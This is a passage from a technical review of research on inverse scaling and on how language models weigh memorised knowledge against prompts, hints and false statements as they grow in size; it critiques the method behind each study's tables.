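| PaLM accuracy (%) | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
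|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap, reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine, one example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Redefine, reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Resisting Correction, one example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Resisting Correction, reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |

(Resisting Correction already includes a few copied sentences in its normal prompt. The "one example" there is a complete extra prompt with its answer.)

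With one example, the decline on Redefine disappears, and all four models score between 65% and 69%. The largest model gains 25 points and the smallest loses 7. On Memo Trap, the largest gains almost 18 points and the smallest about one. The largest model evidently could depart from a memorised phrase more often than its original score suggested. An example about some other phrase can make clear that the task requires an unusual ending, but it doesn't weaken the prior for "fonder". The largest model benefited most from this clue. In terms of the push-and-pull relation, the push from an example grew with size.

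The choice of example matters too. When Wei, Kim and colleagues used one fixed example instead of random ones, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on Memo Trap rather than 44.1%. That difference is larger than the drop from the smallest model's score to the lowest point of the original curve.

The reasoning runs added an explanation to the same fixed example, so the fair comparison is with the fixed example alone. On Memo Trap, reasoning raised the 540-billion-parameter model from 65.9% to 82.5% and the 62-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 90.4%. On Redefine, it helped only the largest model, by about six points. This may be because Redefine mixes several kinds of redefinition. Its worked example treats 998+109 as text, which may not help much with a question about a new value of π.

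The smallest model's scores of 4.5% and 0.8% have a different cause. In the reasoning runs, models had to write the answer themselves and only an exact match counted, so they could no longer get half the items right by guessing between two options. Wei, Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to small models' limited capacity for this kind of reasoning. They also say the upward trend on Redefine is partly due to smaller models doing worse than they did with a plain example.

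McKenzie and colleagues gave Gopher, Chinchilla and Anthropic's models up to 72 examples, but this did not remove inverse scaling in every case. For Gopher on Redefine and Anthropic's models on Memo Trap, the examples raised accuracy at every size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. On Resisting Correction, accuracy improved with the first examples and then dropped at the two highest numbers of examples, which the researchers found unexpected.

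### The distractor-task account

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls and then recovers because each prompt contains a true task and an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. In Memo Trap, the true task is to end the quote as instructed, and the distractor is to recite it. In their account, a small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has memorised the quote but cannot yet follow the instruction, so it does worse than guessing. A large model can do both and ignores the distractor.

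Wei, Kim and colleagues call this account speculative and did not test it. It fits the Memo Trap results fairly well, since PaLM's score starts near 50%, drops, and partly recovers as the model gets larger. It fits Redefine and Resisting Correction less well. If small models could do neither task, the smallest PaLM model should have scored about 50% on both, but it scored 71.5% and 92.6%. A tendency to copy would explain those scores better.

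The account also gives no way to predict the model size at which a curve will turn, and on Redefine the curve had not turned by 540 billion parameters. Measuring the distractor task on its own would be an imperfect test because the two tasks can work together as well as compete, as Wei, Kim and colleagues note. For instance, a model that knows the proverb may more easily recognise an instruction to change it.

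McKenzie and colleagues think that strong-prior tasks are harder to predict than tasks with an obvious distractor. Models could learn when to give the instructions more weight than the pretraining text. But pretraining also rewards a model for matching ordinary text more closely, and in ordinary text "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder". Accuracy would follow a U-shaped curve only if the pull of memorised text grew faster than the ability to follow instructions at small model sizes, and more slowly at large ones. Both papers report accuracy, which combines the two effects, so neither shows whether this happened.

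### Choosing between two completions

Comparing two fixed completions can give a different result from asking a model for an answer. Suppose a model gives "heavy" a probability of 2% and "fonder" 1%, and spreads the other 97% over other continuations (invented figures). It gets the item right, although it would rarely write "heavy" when generating freely. Conversely, a model may rank "fonder" above "heavy" as the next word, yet produce a good answer if it can start again with a different sentence.

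The Memo Trap prompt makes that second case more likely, because it supplies the opening of the proverb and leaves the model to continue from the middle. A person using a chatbot would normally just ask for the changed proverb. McKenzie and colleagues also gave the raw prompts to Anthropic models that expected a dialogue format, and they say that this may have affected the results. GPT-4's below-chance score is therefore poor evidence of how often it would fail a user who made the request in conversation. (It could certainly fail on a similar task. In an example that McKenzie and colleagues show, GPT-4 fixes the spelling mistake in a sentence it was supposed to copy.)

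### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later extended the Redefine idea to 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and to common units of measurement. It tested 19 models from the Llama, Mistral, Claude, Command and Titan families and let them answer in their own words. Some prompts assigned a new value, which could be close to the real one (π as 4.5), far from it (500) or absurd (−10). Others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant. The questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest mostly asked for a first digit, the middle level required a simple calculation, and the hardest required several steps of reasoning.

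Stringli and colleagues call an answer "anchored" if it would have been right under the ordinary value. They conclude that anchoring increases with model size. The table gives the anchoring rate for the three Llama 3 models with the hardest redefinitions.

| Anchored answers (%) | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd value, first digit, free answer | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Absurd value, several steps, free answer | 13 | 13 | 27 |
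| Swapped constant, first digit, free answer | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| Swapped constant, simple calculation, free answer | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| Swapped constant, several steps, free answer | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Swapped constant, several steps, multiple choice | 20 | 73 | 93 |

The increase is clear only on the hardest questions. On simple calculations with swapped constants, the largest model anchored least. The first row most closely matches the prize's original question about the first digit of π, and the 405-billion-parameter model never anchored in that row. Some other capable models did, including Mistral Large on a third of the questions. Each cell covers only 15 questions, so one answer changes a rate by almost seven percentage points. The free-answer rise from 20% to 53% is a change from three questions to eight, while the multiple-choice rise from three to fourteen is harder to attribute to chance.

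Even so, these rates exaggerate the effect of size, much as memorised-answer rates can. Without any redefinition, the smallest Llama model solved 53% of the hardest questions, the middle one 80% and the largest 73%. Dividing the anchoring rates for free answers by these figures gives roughly 38%, 42% and 73%. On that rough measure, the two smaller models differ little, but the largest still has a much higher rate.

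Refusals also make small models look better. On average, 56% of the smallest Llama model's wrong free answers that were not anchored were refusals to accept the redefinition, compared with about 1% for the largest model. Stringli and colleagues interpret the low refusal rate as false confidence, but a model that refuses to redefine π has also failed to follow the instruction, and its refusal does not count as anchoring. Larger models also gave more correct answers under redefinition. Correct and anchored answers can both become more common with size when refusals and muddled answers become rarer, so a context-following rate would be a better measure here than the share of anchored answers.

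Some of the hardest questions also have debatable answers. One prompt redefines π and asks for the Earth's surface area. Redefining a symbol does not change the planet's size, so about 510 million square kilometres is a reasonable answer, and a large model may have memorised that figure without needing π to calculate it. Stringli and colleagues count this answer as anchored. The same problem arises when a prompt redefines the square root of two and asks for the diagonal of a square. These prompts leave unclear whether the user wants a formal exercise or a fact. "What is π multiplied by 3?" is much less ambiguous, and anchoring on questions like that shows no general increase with model size.

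Reasoning helped less than it had with PaLM on Memo Trap. Chain-of-thought prompts did not reliably reduce anchoring, and for many models worked examples reduced it more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet anchored only slightly less when it reasoned at length before answering. Results for units were similar to those for constants, but the models anchored less overall.

### Newer models and other habits

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues reran nine of the prize's tasks on three reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how much the models reasoned before answering. On Resisting Correction, all three improved with more reasoning. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the OpenAI models stayed about the same. On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without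 it, though its accuracy did not fall further as the reasoning got longer.

These results show that more reasoning usually doesn't strengthen the prior's influence on these tasks. They don't show the effect of model size, because each model was compared only with itself. The OpenAI models also had no setting without reasoning, so a drop like Claude Sonnet 4's on Memo Trap could not have appeared in their results. No one seems to have published a rerun of the three tasks on several sizes of a current model family.

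The closest benchmark tests a different kind of prior, the habits a model picks up in fine-tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions that go against these habits, half in Chinese and half in English. Some ask for code without comments, or for ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. Others ask for deliberate spelling mistakes, or for ten easy questions with exactly five answered correctly. Models give free-form answers, which another model grades. Once tuned, this grading agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

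Larger models did better on this benchmark. Without reasoning, Qwen3 scored 30.4% in English at 30 billion parameters and 40.3% at 235 billion. With reasoning, the scores were 49.2% and 54.2%. Across both languages, the larger model scored 5 to 12 points higher than the smaller one, while reasoning added 14 to 30 points. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 76% in each language.

One of the eight categories in *Inverse IFEval*, however, tests whether a model points out a faulty question rather than whether it follows an odd instruction. In one example, a sum comes to 1,520 but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Both Qwen3 models did much worse on this category with reasoning than without it, although reasoning raised their overall scores. The category that asks for wrong answers is closer to Memo Trap, because the model has to hold back facts it has learned. Without reasoning, the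 larger Qwen3 model again did better on it, scoring 21.9% against 14.3% in English.

Larger models do better on *Inverse IFEval*, which counts against a general rule that scale makes models worse at following unusual instructions. This is consistent with the prize results, since a habit of writing bullet points may be easier to override than a proverb.

Studies from 2026 find that priors still interfere with definitions given in the prompt. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) examines annotation, in which a model sorts texts into categories according to a definition in the prompt. Prompting seldom corrected a model's wrong decisions. Many errors remained even after a three-step sequence that added examples, the intended definition and a request to reconsider. It isn't clear how many of these errors come from the prior, since some categories are subjective and a dataset's labels may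 not match its own definition.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes an error much like the one in Resisting Correction. Models judged definitions of technical terms, and the researchers had falsified some of the definitions, for instance by removing an essential part. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. According to the paper, models with broad knowledge fill in the missing part themselves and so overlook the omission. The 78 cases were selected because they show this pattern, so they are not evidence that reasoning models make the error more often overall.

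A two-way choice can hide a partial override, which numerical answers make visible. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tests eight models that take images as well as text, with 8 to 235 billion parameters where the developers disclosed the size. The models estimate physical quantities from a reference measurement in the prompt, which the researchers multiply by a factor α between 0.01 and 100. A model that fully uses the new measurement should multiply its answer by α as well. The responses roughly follow

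new answer = usual answer × α^s,

where s is 1 if the model fully follows the prompt and 0 if it ignores the change. For four of the eight models the median s was about 0.7, so a measurement ten times as large made the answer only about five times as large. Every model, including the strongest, was most accurate when the prompt gave the ordinary measurement.

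## False statements of fact placed before a question

Experiments with false statements are a convenient way to measure how strongly a prior affects a model's answers, because each prompt contradicts one stored fact and researchers can use thousands of facts, some famous and some obscure. Resisting a false statement is not a fault in itself, though, unlike failing to change a proverb on request.

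### Passages with the answer swapped

Longpre and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. They took T5, a Google model that comes in several sizes, and trained it further on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers. Each training question came with one passage retrieved by a search system. For the test, they replaced the answer in each passage with a random one of the same type, such as one date with another.

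The memorization ratio rose from under 15% to 50% or more as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, both on questions from the training set and on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set. On new questions whose answers had not appeared there, the ratio was much lower and rose only in the largest models. The prior behind T5's memorized answers seems to have come largely from the extra training on Natural Questions rather than from pretraining.

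That training also encouraged the models to ignore passages. Retrieved passages often lack the answer, and a model can then get the question right only from memory. When Longpre and colleagues trained on passages that always contained the answer, the ratio fell to almost nothing. Adding altered passages to the training data cut it from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions. Larger models may have learned to ignore passages more thoroughly because they had memorised more answers.

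Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, but this filter doesn't establish that the model had memorised the answer. A small model can take the answer from the passage, and it then has no memorised answer to conflict with the changed passage. Some of the rise from 15% to 50% may therefore occur only because larger models have memorised more answers.

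### Wrong capitals

Yu and colleagues used a simpler design, with base models and a single false sentence in place of a passage. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of research models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how many of its 210 million documents mention each country and city.

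The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital despite the false sentence. Larger models gave the real capital more often overall. As the models grew, they began to do this first for the most frequently mentioned countries, then for rarer ones. We should expect this if the strength of a prior depends on both the number of mentions and the size of the network.

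Models also repeated a false capital more readily when it was an obscure city, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was a famous one, such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite when the false answer was a person's name. T5 accepted popular names more readily than obscure ones, at least on questions close to its training data. The results may differ because a model already associates Beijing with China, so the claim that Beijing is the capital of Poland contradicts two stored facts, while a passage that replaces a saint with a film star usually contradicts only one. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

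Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of fact, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. The invented entities served as a control, showing roughly how a model responds to context when no prior interferes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes/no questions.

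The gap between real and invented entities generally widened with size, and the smallest model had no significant gap. This is good evidence that the pull of priors grows, because a larger model's general skill at using its prompt should affect both groups. However, how often an entity appeared near its answer in the training text explains only a little of the variation in susceptibility, with a rank correlation of −0.23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

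### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Ministral-3 (Mistral) models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact. For each kind, they computed a rank correlation between model size and the memorised-answer rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model gave the memorised answer more often than every smaller one, and 0 would mean no relation.

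| Kind of fact | Prompts | Average memorised-answer rate | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Official languages | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Athletes' sports | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book authors | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founders | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| All kinds pooled | | 24% | 0.53 |

Every correlation is positive and statistically significant. But when Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without a false sentence, none of the GPT-2 models, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name the author of a single book. This changes how the table should be read, because these models couldn't have given a memorised author when the prompt contained a false one, however little the prompt influenced them. Across all six kinds of fact, the share of correct answers without a false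 sentence rose from 13% to 53% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, and from 28% to 64% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models.

A correlation of about 0.8 for authors and founders may therefore mostly reflect that larger models have learned more authors and founders. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had already learned 85% or more of them, so missing knowledge can't produce the size trend. The trend is still there for these two categories, but it is clearly weaker, with the two lowest correlations in the table.

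Pooling also hides large differences between model families. The next table gives the memorised-answer rate for capitals in five groups of models, calculated by averaging the paper's results over ten equal groups of countries.

| Models | Memorised-answer rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion) | 5%, 7%, 13%, 31% |
| Pythia (160 million to 12 billion) | 3%, 10%, 15%, 39%, 64%, 34%, 44% |
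| Qwen3, base (0.6 to 14 billion) | 14%, 13%, 21%, 23%, 28% |
| Qwen3, post-trained (0.6 to 32 billion) | 3%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 1%, 12% |
| Ministral-3, base (3 to 14 billion) | 30%, 43%, 67% |

In the Pythia family, the rate peaks at 2.8 billion parameters and then drops by almost half. That is the largest model Yu and colleagues tested, so they saw only the rise. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so a difference in the amount of data can't explain the drop. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, the rate also rises and then falls sharply, and its correlation with size is only 0.14. In the Ministral-3 base models, the rate rises steadily with size, but this is weak evidence because there are only three models, and three random numbers would be in rising order one time in six.

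The effect of frequency appeared in only some models. Fouilhé and colleagues couldn't count mentions in private training data, so they estimated how common each country's name is in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more likely for common countries. For Pythia-12B, the rate of memorised answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to about 75% for the most common tenth. In the post-trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, there was essentially no relation. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so even the rarest countries may have appeared often enough to be memorised. The frequency estimates may also be inaccurate for Qwen3's training text.

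### Facts that the models know

To control for missing knowledge, researchers can test each model only on facts it can recall without the false statement. This filter reversed the trend with scale in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested several sizes of InstructGPT on passages with swapped answers, following the method of Longpre and colleagues. Larger models stuck to memorised answers more often on the full set of questions, but less often on the questions that each model could answer without a passage.

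Missing knowledge does not seem to explain the whole size trend. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, also controlled for it, using only questions that all five of their models could answer without a passage, and got the opposite result. The models were two sizes of T5 and the PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Larger models gave the altered passage's answer less often, both before and after further training on question answering.

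The filters may explain part of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues filtered separately for each model, which tends to make larger models look easier to persuade, because more obscure facts pass their filters. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same questions, which is a better design in this respect. The two teams also used different models, and InstructGPT's instruction tuning may well have made its larger versions more responsive to passages.

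Li and colleagues found, as Longpre and colleagues had, that poor training data was part of the cause. After ordinary training on question answering, PaLM-62B gave the altered passage's answer on only 15% of questions. It did so on 52% after training on data in which far fewer passages failed to support the expected answer, even though that data contained no false passages. Developers can therefore remove part of a large model's resistance to a passage by improving its training data.

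Other results are also mixed. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that larger models align more closely with stored knowledge in question answering and code generation. *ConflictBank* (2024) tested 12 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on questions they could answer. When the prompt contained two pieces of evidence, larger models within a series had lower memorization ratios. However, the study used multiple-choice questions, and choosing between two pieces of evidence is a different task from reacting to one false sentence.

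Du, Wastl and colleagues ran the largest recent test that filters for facts the model already knows. They started from 3,462 facts about subjects such as authors, capitals and film genres, and wrote a false version of each in 19 phrasings, for a total of 65,778 false statements. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered both of the paired yes/no questions correctly before seeing the false statement.

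In Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the context-following rate fell as models grew. Gemma 3's smallest instruction-tuned model, with 1 billion parameters, accepted almost every false statement, while the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions accepted fewer. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed the context at a high rate at all three sizes. This lack of decline is hard to interpret because the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, so it does less computation per token than the 8-billion-parameter model.

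Filtering for known facts is a good way to address the problem with the book authors. If a model can't name who wrote a book, the filter excludes that book from the model's results, so ignorance no longer counts as following the prompt. The filter works separately for each model, so it has the same bias as the one Zhou and colleagues used. Small Gemma and Llama models followed the false statements more often despite this bias, so the true decline in following them as size increases could be steeper than the measured one.

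But a model that answered both yes/no questions at random would pass the filter a quarter of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model knows 10% of the facts and guesses on the rest. It would pass the filter on 32.5% of the facts, and about two-thirds of those passes would be lucky guesses with no real prior behind them. These guesses would make the small model look easier to persuade. A model that strongly favored "yes" or "no" would have fewer lucky passes, so it is difficult to tell how large this error is.

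Du, Wastl and colleagues dropped any model that passed fewer than 10% of the items, which removed the base versions of Gemma3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. That was reasonable, since Qwen3-1.7B had only 383 usable items, against more than 30,000 for the best models, but it leaves few small models to compare. Only two Gemma base models remain, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and only two Qwen3 base models. Most of the evidence for a decline therefore comes from the three sizes of Llama and from one very small Gemma model that accepted nearly everything.

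### How the wording changes the result

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the size of the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and changed only the wording after it. When the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", post-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 2% to 95%. These models are among the easiest to steer with the first wording and among the hardest with the second.

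This sensitivity was smaller in the older and smaller models. Across five wordings, the memorised-answer rate varied by at most 16 points in the GPT-2 models. In the Pythia family, the variation grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A small model that has only weakly memorised the capital has one answer readily available, the one in the prompt, so rewording the question has little effect. A larger model has two strong candidates, and a phrase like "of course" can be enough to make it give the memorised answer.

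Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the text around the false sentence. The table shows how often Pythia models chose the false capital over the real one when those were the only two options.

| Pythia model | False sentence, then question | 128 tokens about plant cells in between | Sentence says the capital is *not* that city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 90% | 81% |
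| 1 billion | 84% | 70% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 95% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 93% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 81% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 62% | 9% |

The last column suggests a second explanation for the high context-following rates of small models. After reading that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest model still preferred London 97% of the time, so it was repeating the city in the prompt rather than accepting a claim. The 12-billion-parameter model went from 51% to 9% when the sentence contained "not", so it was responding to the sentence's meaning. Context-following therefore declines with size partly because larger models do less blind copying. Such copying also helped small models in the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Filtering for known facts doesn't remove this problem, because a model can copy the city in the prompt even if it can recall the correct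 capital.

In the middle column, a paragraph of irrelevant biology separates the false sentence from the question. Adding it raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%, for no obvious reason. The effect didn't carry over to other families, and the same paragraph lowered context-following by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Ministral-3 models. Repeating the false sentence had a more predictable effect. With two copies in a row, every Pythia model preferred the false capital 85% to 97% of the time.

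A coherent passage had the most consistent effect. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare sentence with about 120 tokens of fluent text that elaborated on the false claim. The share of answers that matched the claim rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and by as much as 57. The largest gains were in models that had resisted the bare sentence, as the Qwen3 base models show:

| Qwen3 base model | Answers matching a bare false sentence | Answers matching a coherent false passage |
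|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 77% | 96% |
| 4 billion | 61% | 95% |
| 8 billion | 39% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 96% |

Context-following falls by 49 points between the smallest and largest models when the context is a bare sentence, but it doesn't fall when the context is a passage. The larger models presumably have stronger priors in both cases, but a passage is enough to overcome them. This makes the size trend look much less serious for anyone who wants to correct a large model's outdated knowledge, but it is less reassuring for anyone hoping that large models will reject misinformation, since an attacker can write a passage as easily as a sentence.

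In these tests, Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the formatting that chat models expect, and limited generated answers to ten tokens. They did this to treat all models alike, but the post-trained models may behave differently in ordinary conversation, particularly those meant to reason before they answer.

Du, Wastl and colleagues varied the false statement itself instead of the question. Averaged over 16 models, six phrasings were significantly more persuasive than chance:

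- talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- formal language
- appeals to an authority, such as a reference book
- suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")
- emotional appeals

Four types of wording were significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France"), reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"), weak claims ("The capital of France might be London") and questions ("Isn't London the capital of France?").

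Much of this ranking is sensible. "Suppose" asks the model to accept something for the sake of argument, so going along with it isn't an error. A brother's belief is poor evidence about France, and "might be" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim. It is harder to justify believing a claim because it begins with "Okay sweetie". The differences between broad types of phrasing appeared to grow with model size in some families, including Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Larger models may therefore be both better at telling a firm claim from a rumour and more resistant in general. An average over all 19 phrasings mixes these two effects.

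### Whether the user wants the claim believed

Yu and colleagues describe their task as ambiguous, and this is a basic limit of the design. "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" could come from a confused user who needs correcting, or it could be the start of a story, a reading exercise or an attention test. The prompt doesn't have enough context to tell which, so neither London nor Warsaw is simply the right answer.

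Behaviour can change a great deal when a prompt makes its purpose clear. Zhou and colleagues attributed their altered passages to a narrator called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This cut the memorization ratio of the largest InstructGPT model from 35.2% to 11.0%, with no worked examples in the prompt. The model's stored facts were the same, but the question was now about Bob's opinion, and a model can report Bob's mistaken claim without asserting it itself.

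Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this more directly in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, using five much larger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions and divided the questions into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time in every group. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more, but still followed it on 72% of the best-known facts. If resistance simply kept growing with size, all five models should have been very hard to persuade.

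This was partly because the models didn't know some of the answers. The study didn't filter for known facts, and without the false sentence the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. But missing knowledge can't explain what happened when the instructions changed. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence the same and told the models either to rely only on the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

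| Model | Followed the false sentence when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could evidently either use the false sentence or ignore it. When it appeared without other context, they probably accepted it almost every time because of how they interpreted the request. They may have treated it as a reading exercise, which is a reasonable guess when a prompt contains one statement and a question about it. In another version, the model first answered from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In that version, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time instead of 98%, and 71% of the time on the best-known facts.

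Clear instructions reduce ambiguity, but they don't always remove the prior's influence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on tasks that required using information from a passage when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge.

Larger models may therefore follow the context less for at least two reasons. They may have stronger priors, or they may be more likely to treat the false statement as a mistake that the user wants corrected. Either would produce the answer "Warsaw". An experiment could separate the two by stating the purpose of each prompt and testing several sizes of one model family, using only facts that every size can recall. Jeripity Venkata stated the purpose but used five unrelated models, while Fouilhé and colleagues and Du, Wastl and colleagues compared sizes but mostly left the purpose unstated.

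## Misleading hints, users' opinions and irrelevant words

A larger model might resist false statements simply because its prompt has less effect on it, in which case it would also respond less to corrections and instructions. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Too Big to Fool* by giving models wrong hints, then checking whether the same models still used correct hints and followed instructions.

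The study compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), Phi-3 (mini and medium) and Mistral (a 7-billion-parameter model and Mixtral 8x22B, which also has a different design). All eight models were instruction-tuned. They answered multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, and the option letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. In the main test, a line after the options gave a wrong answer as a hint, for example "(hint: the correct answer is A)".

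Samsami and colleagues report the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the wrong hint cut Llama 8B's accuracy from 68% to 14%, a relative drop of 79%. Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 58%, a relative drop of 29%. The table gives the relative drops for six of the benchmarks, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

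| Relative drop, smaller → larger model (%) | Llama | Gemma | Phi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79 → 29 | 95 → 64 | 60 → 46 | 58 → 49 |
| ARC (school science) | 63 → 29 | 94 → 52 | 40 → 28 | 62 → 40 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77 → 37 | 100 → 80 | 51 → 39 | 75 → 49 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 100 → 93 | 100 → 86 | 97 → 91 | 94 → 97 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 79 → 100 | 71 → 95 | 93 → 71 | 100 → 92 |
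| LogiQA2 (logic puzzles) | 47 → 55 | 75 → 92 | 32 → 44 | 62 → 68 |

On average, the larger model in each family lost less. Its advantage was large on questions about stored knowledge, but on logic puzzles the larger model lost more in all four families. A model has to work out the answer to a logic puzzle rather than recall it, so it may have no firm prior to weigh against the hint.

Models had little knowledge to draw on in GPQA. Without a hint they scored between 24% and 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. A wrong hint lowered every model's score to 4% or less, and a correct hint raised it to at least 99%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was almost as easy to mislead as the others.

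Dividing by the original accuracy does not fully correct for differences in knowledge. As in Du, Wastl and colleagues' tests, a larger share of a small model's right answers are lucky guesses, which makes the model look easier to mislead. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole gap on MMLU, because the hint plainly overturned many of Llama 8B's right answers that were not guesses.

### Whether larger models ignore the prompt

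Correct hints raised nearly every model's accuracy to between 90% and 100% on most benchmarks, regardless of size, so the larger models were using the hints. The evidence for this is weak on easy questions, where the hint and the prior agree, but stronger on GPQA, where most of the correct answers came from the hint.

The more important control was an instruction to choose a wrong answer on purpose. A model that obeys should lose accuracy, so a bigger drop shows better instruction following. On MMLU, Llama 8B fell from 68% to 43%, and Llama 70B from 82% to 18%. Phi-3 mini fell from 70% to 23%, and Phi-3 medium from 76% to 12%. The larger models, which had resisted a wrong hint, were better at following this unusual instruction, so neglect of the prompt can't explain both results.

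Llama 70B was an exception on ARC, where it obeyed less than Llama 8B, keeping 66% accuracy while the smaller model kept 44%. The Gemma models were also exceptions, as they mostly failed to follow the instruction at all, and the larger one even became more accurate on ARC, rising from 58% to 69%. The larger Gemma model resisted wrong hints better than the smaller one and was worse at obeying on most benchmarks, so its resistance could partly come from responding less to the prompt. But even this model used correct hints almost perfectly.

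As with flipped labels, success also depends on knowledge, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. A model that guesses among four options will pick the right one a quarter of the time, even when told to avoid it. So although the control rules out general neglect of the prompt in three of the four families, it doesn't show that instructions have a stronger effect on larger models. It also doesn't show whether the wrong hint had less influence on larger models or met a stronger prior, since Samsami and colleagues recorded only which option ranked first.

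They also considered whether the larger models had memorised the benchmarks. When they removed the questions from MMLU and left only the options, almost every model still beat chance. DCLM-7B also did, although it was deliberately trained without MMLU, so beating chance without the question is not a sign of memorisation. They conclude that memorisation is unlikely to explain the resistance to hints, but the test does not support a conclusion that strong. A more direct check would have been to give the wrong hints to the copy of Llama 8B that they had trained on the MMLU test questions for comparison.

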